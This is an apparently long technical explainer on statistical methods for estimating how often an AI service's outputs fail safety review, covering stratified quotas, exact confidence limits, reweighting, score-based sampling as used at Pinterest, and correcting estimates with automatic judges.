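*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits this rule of three to a 1983 paper by Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 operations have gone well can rule out only complication rates above about 10%. If 1,217 low-risk reviews find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.25%, or about 2,200 failures a week. That is nearly five times the real number, so reviewers could find no failures in a week even if the low-risk stratum were much worse than it is.

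The rule gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% equally between the two ends, so its upper limit for a clean sample is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), roughly 3.7/*n*. For the low-risk stratum, that is 0.30%.

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. The upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding as few failures as the reviewers did, or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding as many, or more. Clopper and Pearson published these exact binomial limits in 1934. For one failure in 1,217 reviews, the two-sided 95% limits are 0.002% and 0.46%, or 19 to about 4,100 failures in the whole stratum.

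Statisticians disagree about whether exact limits are the best choice. Exact limits contain the true value more often than their stated confidence level, so they are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. In *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) chose exact limits for US health statistics despite the extra width. For a safety team, overstating the uncertainty is usually less harmful than understating it, which favours the exact limits.

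A Bayesian interval also needs a prior, a statement of which rates were plausible before the reviews. With the prior that Bowyer and colleagues use, the 95% upper limit for 1,217 clean reviews is 0.25%, about what the rule of three gives. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, it is 0.16%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn of this kind of conflict between neutral priors in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and recommend a prior that contains real information. They add that deliberately cautious figures may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. The invented service could base its prior on earlier weeks of low-risk reviews, as long as it gave those reviews less weight after the model changed.

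#### Combining the strata

The team still needs a limit for overall prevalence. It can't just add up the three 95% limits, because the chance that at least one of them is wrong is greater than 5%. Spertus and colleagues describe a safe version that builds on a method Wright published in 1991. For three strata, each limit must hold with probability 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%. The team then multiplies each limit by the stratum's share and adds up the results. If the low-risk reviews were clean, the upper limits would be 26.8%, 2.26% and 0.33%, and the overall limit would be

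0.01 × 26.8% + 0.09 × 2.26% + 0.90 × 0.33% ≈ 0.77%

This limit is valid but wasteful, since it allows for all three strata being at their worst in the same week.

For complex surveys, Parker and colleagues use a different method, due to Korn and Graubard. It finds the effective sample size, here the number of random reviews that would give the same standard error, then calculates exact limits as if the survey had been a random sample of that size. However, the standard error is unreliable when reviewers find no failures in a stratum. For the invented service, the effective sample size would rise from about 4,800 to 14,200 without the one low-risk failure. The US standard therefore caps the effective size at the actual sample size, here 2,000. If reviewers find no failures in any stratum, the effective size is undefined, and the standard again uses the actual size.

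| Method | 95% upper limit, no low-risk failures | 95% upper limit, one low-risk failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.36% | 0.51% |
| Exact limits, effective size capped at 2,000 | 0.58% | 0.67% |
| Separate limits added up | 0.77% | 0.92% |

The cap loses the precision gained from stratifying, but it needs only standard software and gives sensible results in both columns. It seems a reasonable default for a weekly report, although it has no guarantee for samples like this one.

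Testing the overall rate directly gives a tighter upper limit with a guarantee. The test rejects a possible overall rate only if the data are inconsistent with every combination of stratum rates that would produce it. The upper limit is the highest rate not rejected. Wendell and Schmee developed such a method for yes-or-no data in 1996. If each combination is tested by its chance of producing an estimate of 0.290% or less, the limit for a week with no low-risk failures is roughly 0.6%.

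Spertus and colleagues note that Wendell and Schmee's calculation becomes impractical with many strata. They designed their own tests for checking election results against paper ballots. These tests multiply the evidence from the strata together and let auditors stop as soon as it is strong enough. In simulated audits, the tests needed substantially smaller samples than earlier methods.

The team can reuse separate limits if the mix of outputs changes, but adding them up gives a wider overall interval. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates how much wider for intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. In a simplified case with equal strata, the overall interval is wider by a factor of at least the square root of the number of strata, or about 1.7 for three strata. Hait recommends accepting the wider interval only when the separate results are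 needed for their own sake.

### Estimates for a subgroup

The service's manager also wants a failure rate for conversations in languages other than English. These conversations occur in every stratum, and the team didn't set a quota for them. The sampling weights still work. The team adds up the weights of the non-English failures and divides by the number of non-English outputs. Suppose the reviews contained the following:

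| Stratum | Non-English reviews | Failures | Outputs represented | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 15 | 2,479 | 620 |
| Medium risk | 110 | 2 | 18,299 | 333 |
| Low risk | 240 | 0 | 177,486 | 0 |
| All | 410 | 17 | 198,264 | 953 |

The raw rate, 17 out of 410, is 4.1%. If the logs show that exactly 200,000 outputs were not in English, the reweighted estimate is 953/200,000 = 0.476%. If nobody has counted them, the team divides by the estimated number instead and gets 953/198,264 = 0.480%. Dobi and colleagues use both versions. Pinterest draws one sample a day and uses it to estimate prevalence by country, age of content and part of the site, taking denominators from the logs when available.

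To get the correct standard error, the team can keep all 2,000 records and count every English output as zero. Lumley (2024), in *Estimates in subpopulations*, explains that deleting the English reviews and treating the other 410 as a separate survey gives the right estimate but the wrong standard error. The team never fixed the number of non-English reviews in each stratum, so that number would vary from sample to sample, and the shortened file doesn't account for this variation. UCLA OARC's *How can I analyze a subpopulation of my survey data in Stata* also advises keeping all the records and describes the software option for doing this analysis.

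The mistake may be small when failures are rare. In this example, the correct standard error is 0.140 percentage points and the wrong one is 0.136. The lack of low-risk failures matters far more. If the week's single low-risk failure had been in Spanish instead of English, the non-English estimate would have been 0.846%. By the rule of three, 240 reviews that found no failures rule out only low-risk failure rates above 1.25%, or about 2,200 failures.

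### Correcting to known totals after sampling

Sometimes a team learns something useful about the outputs only after drawing the sample. Post-stratification uses this information to adjust the weights so that the weighted sample matches known totals.

Suppose the service had no classifier when it drew 2,000 outputs at random, and then acquired one and scored the whole week's outputs. The sample turns out to contain 30 high-risk outputs, when 20 would be expected:

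| Stratum | Outputs | Reviews | Failures | Weight before | Weight after | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 30 | 6 | 500 | 333 | 2,000 |
| Medium risk | 90,000 | 180 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Low risk | 900,000 | 1,790 | 1 | 500 | 503 | 503 |

The adjustment lowers the estimate from 9/2,000, or 0.45%, to 3,503 failures in a million outputs, or 0.35%. It removes the error that came from drawing too many risky outputs, so over many samples it gives about the same precision as proportional quotas. It can't reproduce the benefit of Neyman quotas, because the experts have already read 1,790 low-risk outputs and only 30 high-risk ones.

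Post-stratification needs some reviews in every group. Like ordinary stratification, it helps only if the groups fail at different rates. Adjusting the earlier Neyman sample to the known number of non-English outputs would leave its estimate at 0.364%.

Teams also adjust weights when some reviews are missing, a correction covered in the UN Statistics Division's *Construction and use of sample weights*. If the experts finished only 200 of the 242 high-risk reviews, each finished one would get a weight of 50 instead of 41.3. This treats the missing outputs as similar to the reviewed ones, which is reasonable if a reviewer was ill for a day but not if reviewers skipped the longest or most distressing conversations. In that case, adjusting by stratum size won't remove the bias, and the team needs to have those conversations reviewed.

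### Kish's effective sample size

Unequal weights can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of reviewed output *i*. If all the weights are equal, the result is the actual number of reviews. For the invented service's Neyman sample, it is 1,000,000² / 680,956,573 ≈ 1,469.

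With these quotas, 2,000 stratified reviews give the precision of about 6,100 random ones, although Kish's formula puts the equivalent at fewer than 1,500. The formula uses only the weights, so it includes the precision lost to unequal sampling but not the precision gained by reviewing more outputs where verdicts vary more. It is accurate when the weights are unrelated to the quantity being measured, as they were with the classifier that scored at random. The standard error in that case was 0.151 percentage points, which is what 1,469 random reviews would give.

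The number is still useful for other questions about the same sample. If the team used the 2,000 reviews to estimate what share of responses contain a spelling mistake, and spelling mistakes were unrelated to risk, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,469 randomly sampled responses. A design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a random sample of the same size would give. It differs from one estimate to another within a single survey, as the UN Statistics Division explains in its chapter on design effects.

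Choosing quotas to maximize Kish's number would be a mistake, because it always leads to proportional quotas. Hait recommends using the number to diagnose samples already collected, not to design new ones. Even as a diagnostic, it can miss problems. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score gradually losing its ability to separate violations from harmless content, the confidence interval widened by up to 63%, while Kish's number stayed roughly flat. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations found.

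### What to record when the sample is drawn

All these calculations depend on facts that the team knows when it draws the sample and may not be able to recover later. For each reviewed output, it should store:

- the stratum that the output was in when the team drew it
- the quota for that stratum, along with the number of reviews completed
- the number of outputs in the stratum at that time
- the date of the draw and the period that the frame covered.

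If the stratum labels are lost, the verdicts are almost useless for measuring prevalence. Suppose 56 of 2,000 reviewed outputs failed. Even if the team still had the quotas and stratum sizes, it couldn't tell which weight to give each failure. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.23%, if all 56 were high-risk, to 4.1%, if all were low-risk. More careful analysis can't narrow that range, because the verdicts don't record which stratum each output came from.

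Running the classifier again may not help either. Users may have deleted some conversations, and a newer version of the classifier will sort the rest differently. Suppose a new version puts 20,000 outputs in the high-risk stratum and 80,000 in the medium-risk one, and the team combines these sizes with the old failure rates. The estimate rises from 0.364% to 0.561%, although the outputs and verdicts are the same, because the new sizes don't describe the strata the team sampled from.

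The date matters because the weights apply to only one draw. If the high-risk stratum grew to 20,000 outputs the following week and its quota stayed at 242, each high-risk failure in that week's sample would represent 83 outputs instead of 41. A team that pools several weeks in one file without dates can't give each failure its correct weight.

Pinterest stores the sampled items with their weights and breakdown by segment, along with the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model. When it replaces the model that produces the risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, because changing the scores should affect only the precision. A larger gap would suggest a mistake in the sampling or weights.

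## Should each output have its own sampling probability instead?

A stratified design gives every output in a stratum the same chance of review, so the chance changes only at the boundaries. In the invented service, Neyman quotas give an output just below the top boundary a 0.6% chance and one just above it a 2.4% chance, even if their scores are nearly the same. The team could instead drop the strata and calculate each output's probability from its score, because the Horvitz-Thompson formula works with any inclusion probabilities as long as none is zero.

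### Drawing by score and correcting for it

The simplest method draws outputs one at a time and puts each one back, so that the same output can come up twice. Each output has a weight based on its score, and its chance of selection at each draw, *q*ᵢ, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After *n* draws from *N* outputs, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of prevalence is

(1/*N*) × (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

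where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In any one draw, the average value of *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is Σ *q*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, which is the total number of failures, so the estimate is unbiased. As Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains, this estimator is for draws with replacement, while Horvitz-Thompson works with or without it. The variance is also easy to estimate. If *F* is the estimated number of failures, *Unequal probability sampling*, an online textbook chapter, gives the variance of *F* as

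Σ (*y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ − *F*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz first showed that selecting units in proportion to their size sometimes helps. Their 1949 paper, *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, then gave a method for finding the probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost.

For rare failures, the best weight is the square root of an output's chance of failure, rather than the chance itself. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) starts with a model's prediction for every item and uses human labels to correct it. The optimal sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. If the prediction is that no output fails, the expected squared error is the output's chance of failure. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) mentions a nearly identical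 score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and credits it to Neyman allocation.

Suppose the invented service's scores are accurate failure probabilities and, for simplicity, that all outputs in a score interval have the same probability. From the lowest interval to the highest, these probabilities are 0.03%, 0.08%, 0.18%, 0.6%, 1.1%, 2.2%, 12.5%, 30% and 41%. With square-root weights and 2,000 draws, each sampled failure represents 25 failures if it comes from the top interval and 931 if it comes from the bottom one.

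| Design | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Three strata, Neyman quotas | 0.074 | 54 |
| Nine strata, Neyman quotas | 0.071 | 59 |
| Individual weights, square root of score | 0.072 | 68 |
| Individual weights, score itself | 0.129 | 311 |

Individual probabilities barely improve on three strata, because three well-chosen groups already capture most of the useful differences in risk. Weighting each output's probability by its risk score finds 46 times as many failures as random review but is no more precise. Quotas proportional to failures, discussed earlier, had the same problem.

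### How Pinterest draws its sample

Pinterest samples images and other content this way every day. Its target is the share of views that went to violating content, so an item with many views matters more. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is the risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. For example, take one image with 1,000 views and a score of 0.8, and another with 100 views and a score of 0.2. Ignoring ε, which is tiny, the table shows how much likelier the first image is to come up in a draw.

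| ν (views) | γ (score) | First image's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times |
| 0 | 1 | 4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 40 times |
| 1 | 2 | 160 times |

Pinterest uses ν = 1 and γ = 1. A value of ν between 0 and 1 would reduce the influence of a few very popular items.

The constant ε gives every item with at least one view some chance of selection, even if its score is near zero. New content may not have a score yet, so the system fills in a value such as the day's median. Without these two rules, the sample could miss whole classes of content, and reweighting could not correct for their absence.

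Pinterest estimates prevalence by dividing the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items, where each item's weight is one divided by its draw probability. With ν = 1, views cancel out, and each violation counts in proportion to 1/(*s* + ε). A violation with a score of 0.1 therefore counts eight times as much as one with a score of 0.8.

With tens of millions of items a day, sorting the whole list would be cumbersome. Weighted reservoir sampling needs only one pass and holds only *m* items in memory, where *m* is the sample size:

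1. For each item, pick a random number *U* between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the item's key, −log(*U*)/*w*.
3. Keep the item if its key is among the *m* smallest so far, and discard it otherwise.

A larger weight makes a small key more likely. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (2010) describes an equivalent version that keeps the largest values of *U*^(1/*w*). In either version, an item of weight 3 ranks ahead of an item of weight 1 three times out of four. Reservoir sampling never selects the same item twice, so the Hansen-Hurwitz formula is an approximation. Pinterest also stores the largest key it kept, τ, and can use it to approximate an item's inclusion probability as 1 − exp(−*w*τ).

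Dobi and colleagues compared a year of these samples with samples drawn by views alone, using the same number of labels. They withhold the prevalence figures and identify three policy areas by letter. The label volumes and detectable changes are for typical configurations.

| Policy area | Increase in share of violations in the sample | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
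| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

A detectable change is a difference between two seven-day averages that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. It is expressed relative to the area's average prevalence. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case.

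Human experts could not label this much content, so a language model supplies most of the labels, and people check a random subsample drawn with the same design. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the model must also do well enough on items that policy experts have labelled. If area C had only 2,000 labels a week instead of 70,000, its smallest detectable change would rise from 5% to about 30%.

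### Choosing the exponent

The increases of 6 to 11 times in the share of violations don't guarantee more precise estimates. Dobi and colleagues tested precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

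The best exponent was therefore near 2 in this simulation, whereas it is ½ for the invented service. They differ because the invented service's scores are failure probabilities and the simulation's are not. In the simulation, harmless items score 0.2 on average and violations 0.8, but violations are so rare that an item scoring 0.5 has only a 0.5% chance of being a violation. The chance is about 0.001% at a score of 0.2 and about 72% at 0.8. The simulation's scores greatly understate these differences in risk, and a higher exponent partly makes up for that.

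A team needs to know how its scores relate to actual failures before it can choose γ. Dobi and colleagues recommend running γ = 0 and γ = 1 side by side for a few days, then using the smallest value that finds enough violations while keeping the weights reasonably even.

### What a bad score does

Individual probabilities are more vulnerable than strata to the classifier's confident mistakes. Suppose the invented service's classifier gives 100 of the 450 low-risk failures a score of one in a million. In a stratified design, they stay in the low-risk stratum, and each one that experts find represents 740 failures. With square-root weights, each would represent about 16,000. The experts would find none of them in nearly every week, but when they did find one, it would add 1.6 percentage points to that week's estimate.

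| Design | Standard error, accurate scores | Standard error, 100 failures badly scored |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Three strata, Neyman quotas | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Individual weights, square root of score | 0.072 | 0.143 |
| The same, with a quarter of draws made at random | 0.073 | 0.080 |

The last row shows a remedy with little downside. If the team gives every output an equal chance in a quarter of its draws, no output can have a weight above 2,000, four times its weight in a simple random sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing language models that rarely fail, uses the same kind of mixture to limit its weights.

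Pinterest's ε also, in effect, mixes in a little sampling by views alone. But in the simulation ε was one millionth and the average score was about 0.2, so only about five in a million draws came from this part. That means every item can still be drawn, but it is far too little to limit the weights. A team worried about confident mistakes would need a much larger ε.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. When they estimated approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a 2020 survey, sampling people by a model's uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling if the model had been trained on little data. Using a language model's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label also often gave wide intervals, because such models tend to be overconfident. To fix this, they use early labels to estimate how far to move the sampling probabilities towards uniform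 ones, and allow for error in that estimate. In their experiments, this method was essentially never worse than either uniform or uncertainty-based sampling. They recommend raising the original probabilities to a power below one, which is much like lowering γ.

Uncertainty-based sampling can work best when mixed with a large share of uniform sampling. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixture typically gave uniform sampling three quarters of the weight. The paper's own method, OPAL, showed no consistent need for extra mixing.

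*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how many dollars of private grants to US universities were for research, based on short descriptions that people had labelled. With a budget of 100 labels, sampling by dollars and predicted error reduced the typical error by 42% compared with sampling by dollars alone. That design used its first labels to correct the predictions. With uncorrected predictions, sampling by predicted error did worse than sampling by dollars. Without a minimum sampling probability for every description, the confidence intervals missed the true total too often.

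### Using scores within strata

A team can also keep its strata and use individual probabilities inside them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose this for monitoring classifiers that rarely make mistakes. Importance sampling is the general name for drawing some items more often than others and correcting with weights. Their estimate is

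Σ *W*ₕ × (1/*n*ₕ) × Σ *y*ᵢ/(*N*ₕ*q*ᵢ)

The inner sum runs over the draws from stratum *h*, and *q*ᵢ is now the chance of selecting output *i* at each draw from its stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro set quotas proportional to stratum size because they consider Neyman allocation impractical without many labels.

The combined design beats ordinary stratified sampling with the same quotas if drawing by score lowers the average variance per draw across strata, weighted by stratum size. The variance can rise in some strata as long as it falls enough in others.

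The comparison with plain importance sampling is less simple. Fixed quotas stop the number of draws in each stratum from varying by chance, but proportional quotas also take reviews away from the risky strata that plain importance sampling would favour. Let *r*ₕ be the share of draws that plain importance sampling makes in stratum *h*, and *T*ₕ the variance of its weighted verdicts there. The combined design is at least as precise if

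Σ *r*ₕ(*r*ₕ/*W*ₕ − 1)*T*ₕ ≤ Σ *r*ₕ(*W*ₕ*p*ₕ/*r*ₕ − *p*)²

The left side is the loss from moving the reviews, and the right side is the gain from fixing the quotas. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro print a different condition, which is wrong in general. In their proof, they treat the average weighted verdict in a stratum as that stratum's error rate, but the two are equal only if plain importance sampling already draws from each stratum in proportion to its size. Under their condition, the combined design would be the better choice for the invented service, but its standard error with proportional quotas would be 0.117 percentage points, compared with 0.072 for individual weights alone. Neyman quotas would reduce it to 0.071.

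Their experiments don't depend on that proof. The table shows each design's efficiency relative to random sampling. An efficiency of 2 means the design needs half as many labels as random sampling for the same error.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, as images) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Digits (pen-drawn digits, as measurements) | 3.78% | 80 | Not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
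| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The company data are closest to a safety review because errors are so rare. Combining the methods clearly helped there with 500 labels, but with 2,500 the difference was well within the margin of error. On the breast cancer data, drawing by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. For the credit card default data, the summary reports an efficiency of 1.42 with 500 labels, but in the detailed results the combined design did slightly worse than random sampling at four of the eight sample sizes.

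In the MNIST test, stratifying by the classifier's predicted digit was useless on its own. The exponent on the score mattered more, and raising it from ¼ to ½ increased the combined design's efficiency from 8.97 to 14.36. An adaptive method that updated its probabilities as labels arrived had an efficiency of 10.31. On Digits, plain importance sampling with 80 labels had an efficiency of 3.44 with an exponent of ½ and 1.65 with an exponent of 1. Both results fit the square-root rule, since the scores measured the classifier's uncertainty, which roughly tracked its chance of error.

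### Explaining and auditing the sample

A stratified sample is easier to explain. The team can tell a manager that experts read 242 of the 10,000 high-risk outputs, so each output they read represents about 41. With individual probabilities, the team has to explain a formula, an exponent and weights that differ between outputs.

Strata also suit reviews with several purposes. *Unequal probability sampling* warns that probabilities optimised for each output suit only one variable, and says statisticians running multi-purpose surveys generally prefer stratification. Neyman quotas have the same problem to a lesser degree. For a trait unrelated to risk, such as spelling mistakes, 2,000 reviews would give about as much precision as 1,470 random ones under the three-stratum design, and about as much as 1,330 under square-root weights. Quotas can also guarantee a minimum number of reviews for a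 small harm domain, while individual probabilities leave that number to chance.

An auditor can check a stratified sample using the stratum labels, the three stratum sizes and the three quotas, and the weights must add up to exactly one million. Under square-root weights, the total would typically be off by about 16,000 even without a mistake, so a small error could go unnoticed. The auditor would also need the score of every reviewed output, the formula, and the sum of the square-root weights over all outputs, which can only be checked with the whole week's scores.

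For a team with 2,000 expert reviews a week, these drawbacks probably outweigh a reduction of 0.002 percentage points in the standard error. Individual probabilities make more sense at Pinterest, where one item may have a few views and another many thousands, so a few strata would group very different items together. Koomullil's grant descriptions vary as widely in dollars, and the human-labelled sample combined strata with individual probabilities. The strata were based on labels from several automatic classifiers, and within each stratum a description's chance of selection was proportional to the dollars it covered.

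## What can automatic judges add, and what if labels are wrong?

An automatic judge is a model that grades outputs in place of an expert or alongside one. Once a team has defined its strata, it can use a judge in two more ways. Before the review, it can use the judge's confidence in place of the unknown failure rates in Neyman's formula, so it doesn't need a pilot. After the review, it can use the judge's grades for outputs that no expert read to make the estimate more precise.

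### Quotas without a pilot

Suppose the judge gives every output a probability of failure. The team averages these probabilities in each stratum and uses the average, *s*ₕ, as that stratum's failure rate.

Moderate errors in these averages do little harm, just as moderate errors in guessed rates do. But if an overconfident judge's average for the low-risk stratum were a hundred times too low, that stratum would get only 269 reviews, and the standard error would rise from 0.074 to 0.127 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample.

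A smaller model can take the place of the judge. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (May 2026), Liu and colleagues estimate how often a language model answers benchmark questions wrongly:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The team calculates the semantic entropy of the ten answers, which measures how much they differ in meaning and is zero if they all agree.
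3. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size.
4. In each stratum, the team finds the average share of answers that match the most common one. It uses this share as *s*ₕ, with the offset of 0.75 described earlier.

On one of their four benchmarks, which had 3,000 academic questions, the researchers compared quota rules for the same five strata. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, the mean squared error was 91.4% of random sampling's with proportional quotas, 83.7% with the smaller model's quotas, and 82.8% with quotas based on the true standard deviations, which are the theoretical best. Results for single budgets are noisy. At 100 labels, the smaller model's quotas appeared to beat the theoretical best by five points, which must be largely chance.

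All four benchmarks have answers that software can check. When a model gives different answers to an exam question, some must be wrong. But a model may give a distressed user the same dangerous advice every time, and semantic entropy would then be zero. Semantic entropy is therefore probably a weaker guide to harm than to difficulty.

### Correcting the estimate

The second use of a judge starts from its failure rate over all outputs, then corrects that rate with the expert reviews. Let *J*ₕ be the share of all outputs in stratum *h* that the judge fails, *j*ₕ the share of the reviewed outputs that it fails, and *r*ₕ the share of the reviewed outputs that the experts fail. The corrected estimate is

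Σ *W*ₕ × (*J*ₕ + (*r*ₕ − *j*ₕ))

Suppose the judge fails 18.8% of the 10,000 high-risk outputs. Of the 242 that experts review, the experts fail 50 (20.7%) and the judge fails 48 (19.8%). The difference is 2 outputs in 242, or 0.8%, so the corrected rate is 18.8% + 0.8% = 19.6%. The judge failed a larger share of the sample than of the whole stratum, so the correction lowers the experts' figure from 20.7% to 19.6%, which in this example is closer to the true rate of 20%.

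The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. The reviewed outputs are a random sample of the stratum, so *j*ₕ equals *J*ₕ on average and the two cancel. A poor judge can only make the estimate less precise. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* gives the exact variance for a randomised trial. For a single average over a fixed set of outputs, it reduces to

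Σ *W*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *D*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

This is the ordinary stratified variance with *S*ₕ replaced by *D*ₕ, the standard deviation of the difference between the expert's verdict and the judge's. The correction therefore helps in a stratum only if this difference varies less than the expert's verdicts do.

When failures are rare, a judge that seems accurate can easily fail this test. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs in every stratum. Among 1,217 low-risk reviews, it would flag about 13 outputs, while the experts would flag fewer than one. The difference between the judge's and the experts' verdicts would vary far more than the experts' verdicts alone, and the standard error of the overall estimate would rise from 0.074 to 0.26 percentage points.

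Applying only part of the correction solves this problem. The stratum's rate becomes *r*ₕ + λₕ(*J*ₕ − *j*ₕ), where the weight λₕ is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. The best weight is the slope of a regression line that predicts the expert's verdict from the judge's.

| Stratum | *S*ₕ | *D*ₕ, full correction | Best weight | *D*ₕ, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.93 | 0.165 |
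| Medium risk | 0.0995 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.076 |
| Low risk | 0.0224 | 0.0997 | 0.04 | 0.0219 |

With the best weights and the same quotas, the standard error would be 0.065 percentage points. In practice, the team must estimate the weights from its reviews. In a week with no low-risk failures, the estimated weight for that stratum is zero, so the correction has no effect there.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses the same idea to calculate how many expert ratings a study needs. Let *R*² be the share of the variance in expert ratings that the judge's ratings explain. If a study would need 200 expert ratings without a judge and *R*² is 0.7, then 65 are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce the number below 200 × (1 − *R*²) = 60. The invented judge has an *R*² of 0.83 in the high-risk stratum and 0.04 in the low-risk one, so it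 could replace most of the high-risk reviews but almost none of the low-risk reviews, which take up most of the budget.

### Quotas for a corrected estimate

Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) introduced the stratified version, with a separate weight for each stratum, in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They proved that stratifying with proportional quotas never makes the corrected average less precise in large samples.

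They also derived the best quotas, which are proportional to *N*ₕ*D*ₕ instead of *N*ₕ*S*ₕ. Experts should read more where the judge's mistakes are hardest to predict, which is not always where failures are most common. For the invented service, the quotas would be 117, 483 and 1,400. The standard error would fall slightly further, to 0.063. But the experts would find about 29 failures a week instead of 54, because the judge would replace much of their reading in the high-risk stratum.

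*D*ₕ is as hard to know in advance as *S*ₕ, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. If the team uses the judge's probability of failure, *c*, as the judge's grade for each output, the estimated variance of the gap is the average of *c*(1 − *c*) over the stratum. Wrong probabilities lead to poor quotas, but the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples.

They tested the method on three collections, using ten strata based on the judge's scores. Compared with human ratings alone, it narrowed the confidence interval by up to about 20% for Seahorse (machine-written summaries that people had checked against their sources), 30% for AttributedQA (answers with cited evidence) and 35% for photographs of galaxies. Without strata, the correction narrowed the interval by about 10%, 20% and 25%. For Seahorse, the paper also reports that 300 human ratings with a judge gave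 about as narrow an interval as 600 without one, although a 20% narrower interval would make 300 ratings equivalent to only about 470.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* reports a similar gain on 25,996 student essays that both people and ChatGPT had scored. ChatGPT scored essays too high in every stratum, by an average of 0.55 points in one and 3.38 in another. Such differences make strata useful for a corrected estimate, because fixed quotas stop the average gap from depending on how many essays of each kind the sample happens to include. The table compares designs in which people score 30% of the essays.

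| Design | Variance relative to scoring every essay by hand |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no correction | 3.31 |
| Random sample with correction | 2.55 |
| Proportional quotas with correction | 1.93 |
| Best quotas with correction | 1.88 |

Even the best quotas, which the researchers calculated from the true variances, hardly improved on proportional ones. The researchers recommend proportional quotas as the default. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* likewise finds that unequal quotas save up to 12.9% of reviews when *R*² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in another, but barely 2% when it is 0.6 and 0.3.

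### Does the correction still help once the strata exist?

Neither the Seahorse test nor the essay study included strata without the correction, so their gains could have come mostly from the strata, which need no correction formula.

Another group, Liu and colleagues, made the missing comparison in October 2026 in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used four collections that people had already labelled in full:

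| Collection | Items | Human label | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two responses is better | Mistral or Qwen |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | The same | Mistral or Qwen |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | The same | Mistral or Qwen |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS |

The preference collections gave eight comparisons, since Chatbot Arena supplied two targets, and AttributedQA gave 19 more. The researchers hid the human labels, used the judge's scores to divide each collection (or each natural group in it, such as coding tasks) into ten bins with equal numbers of items, and revealed labels for a quarter of the items. They then calculated the estimate with and without the correction from the same labels, so any difference came from the correction.

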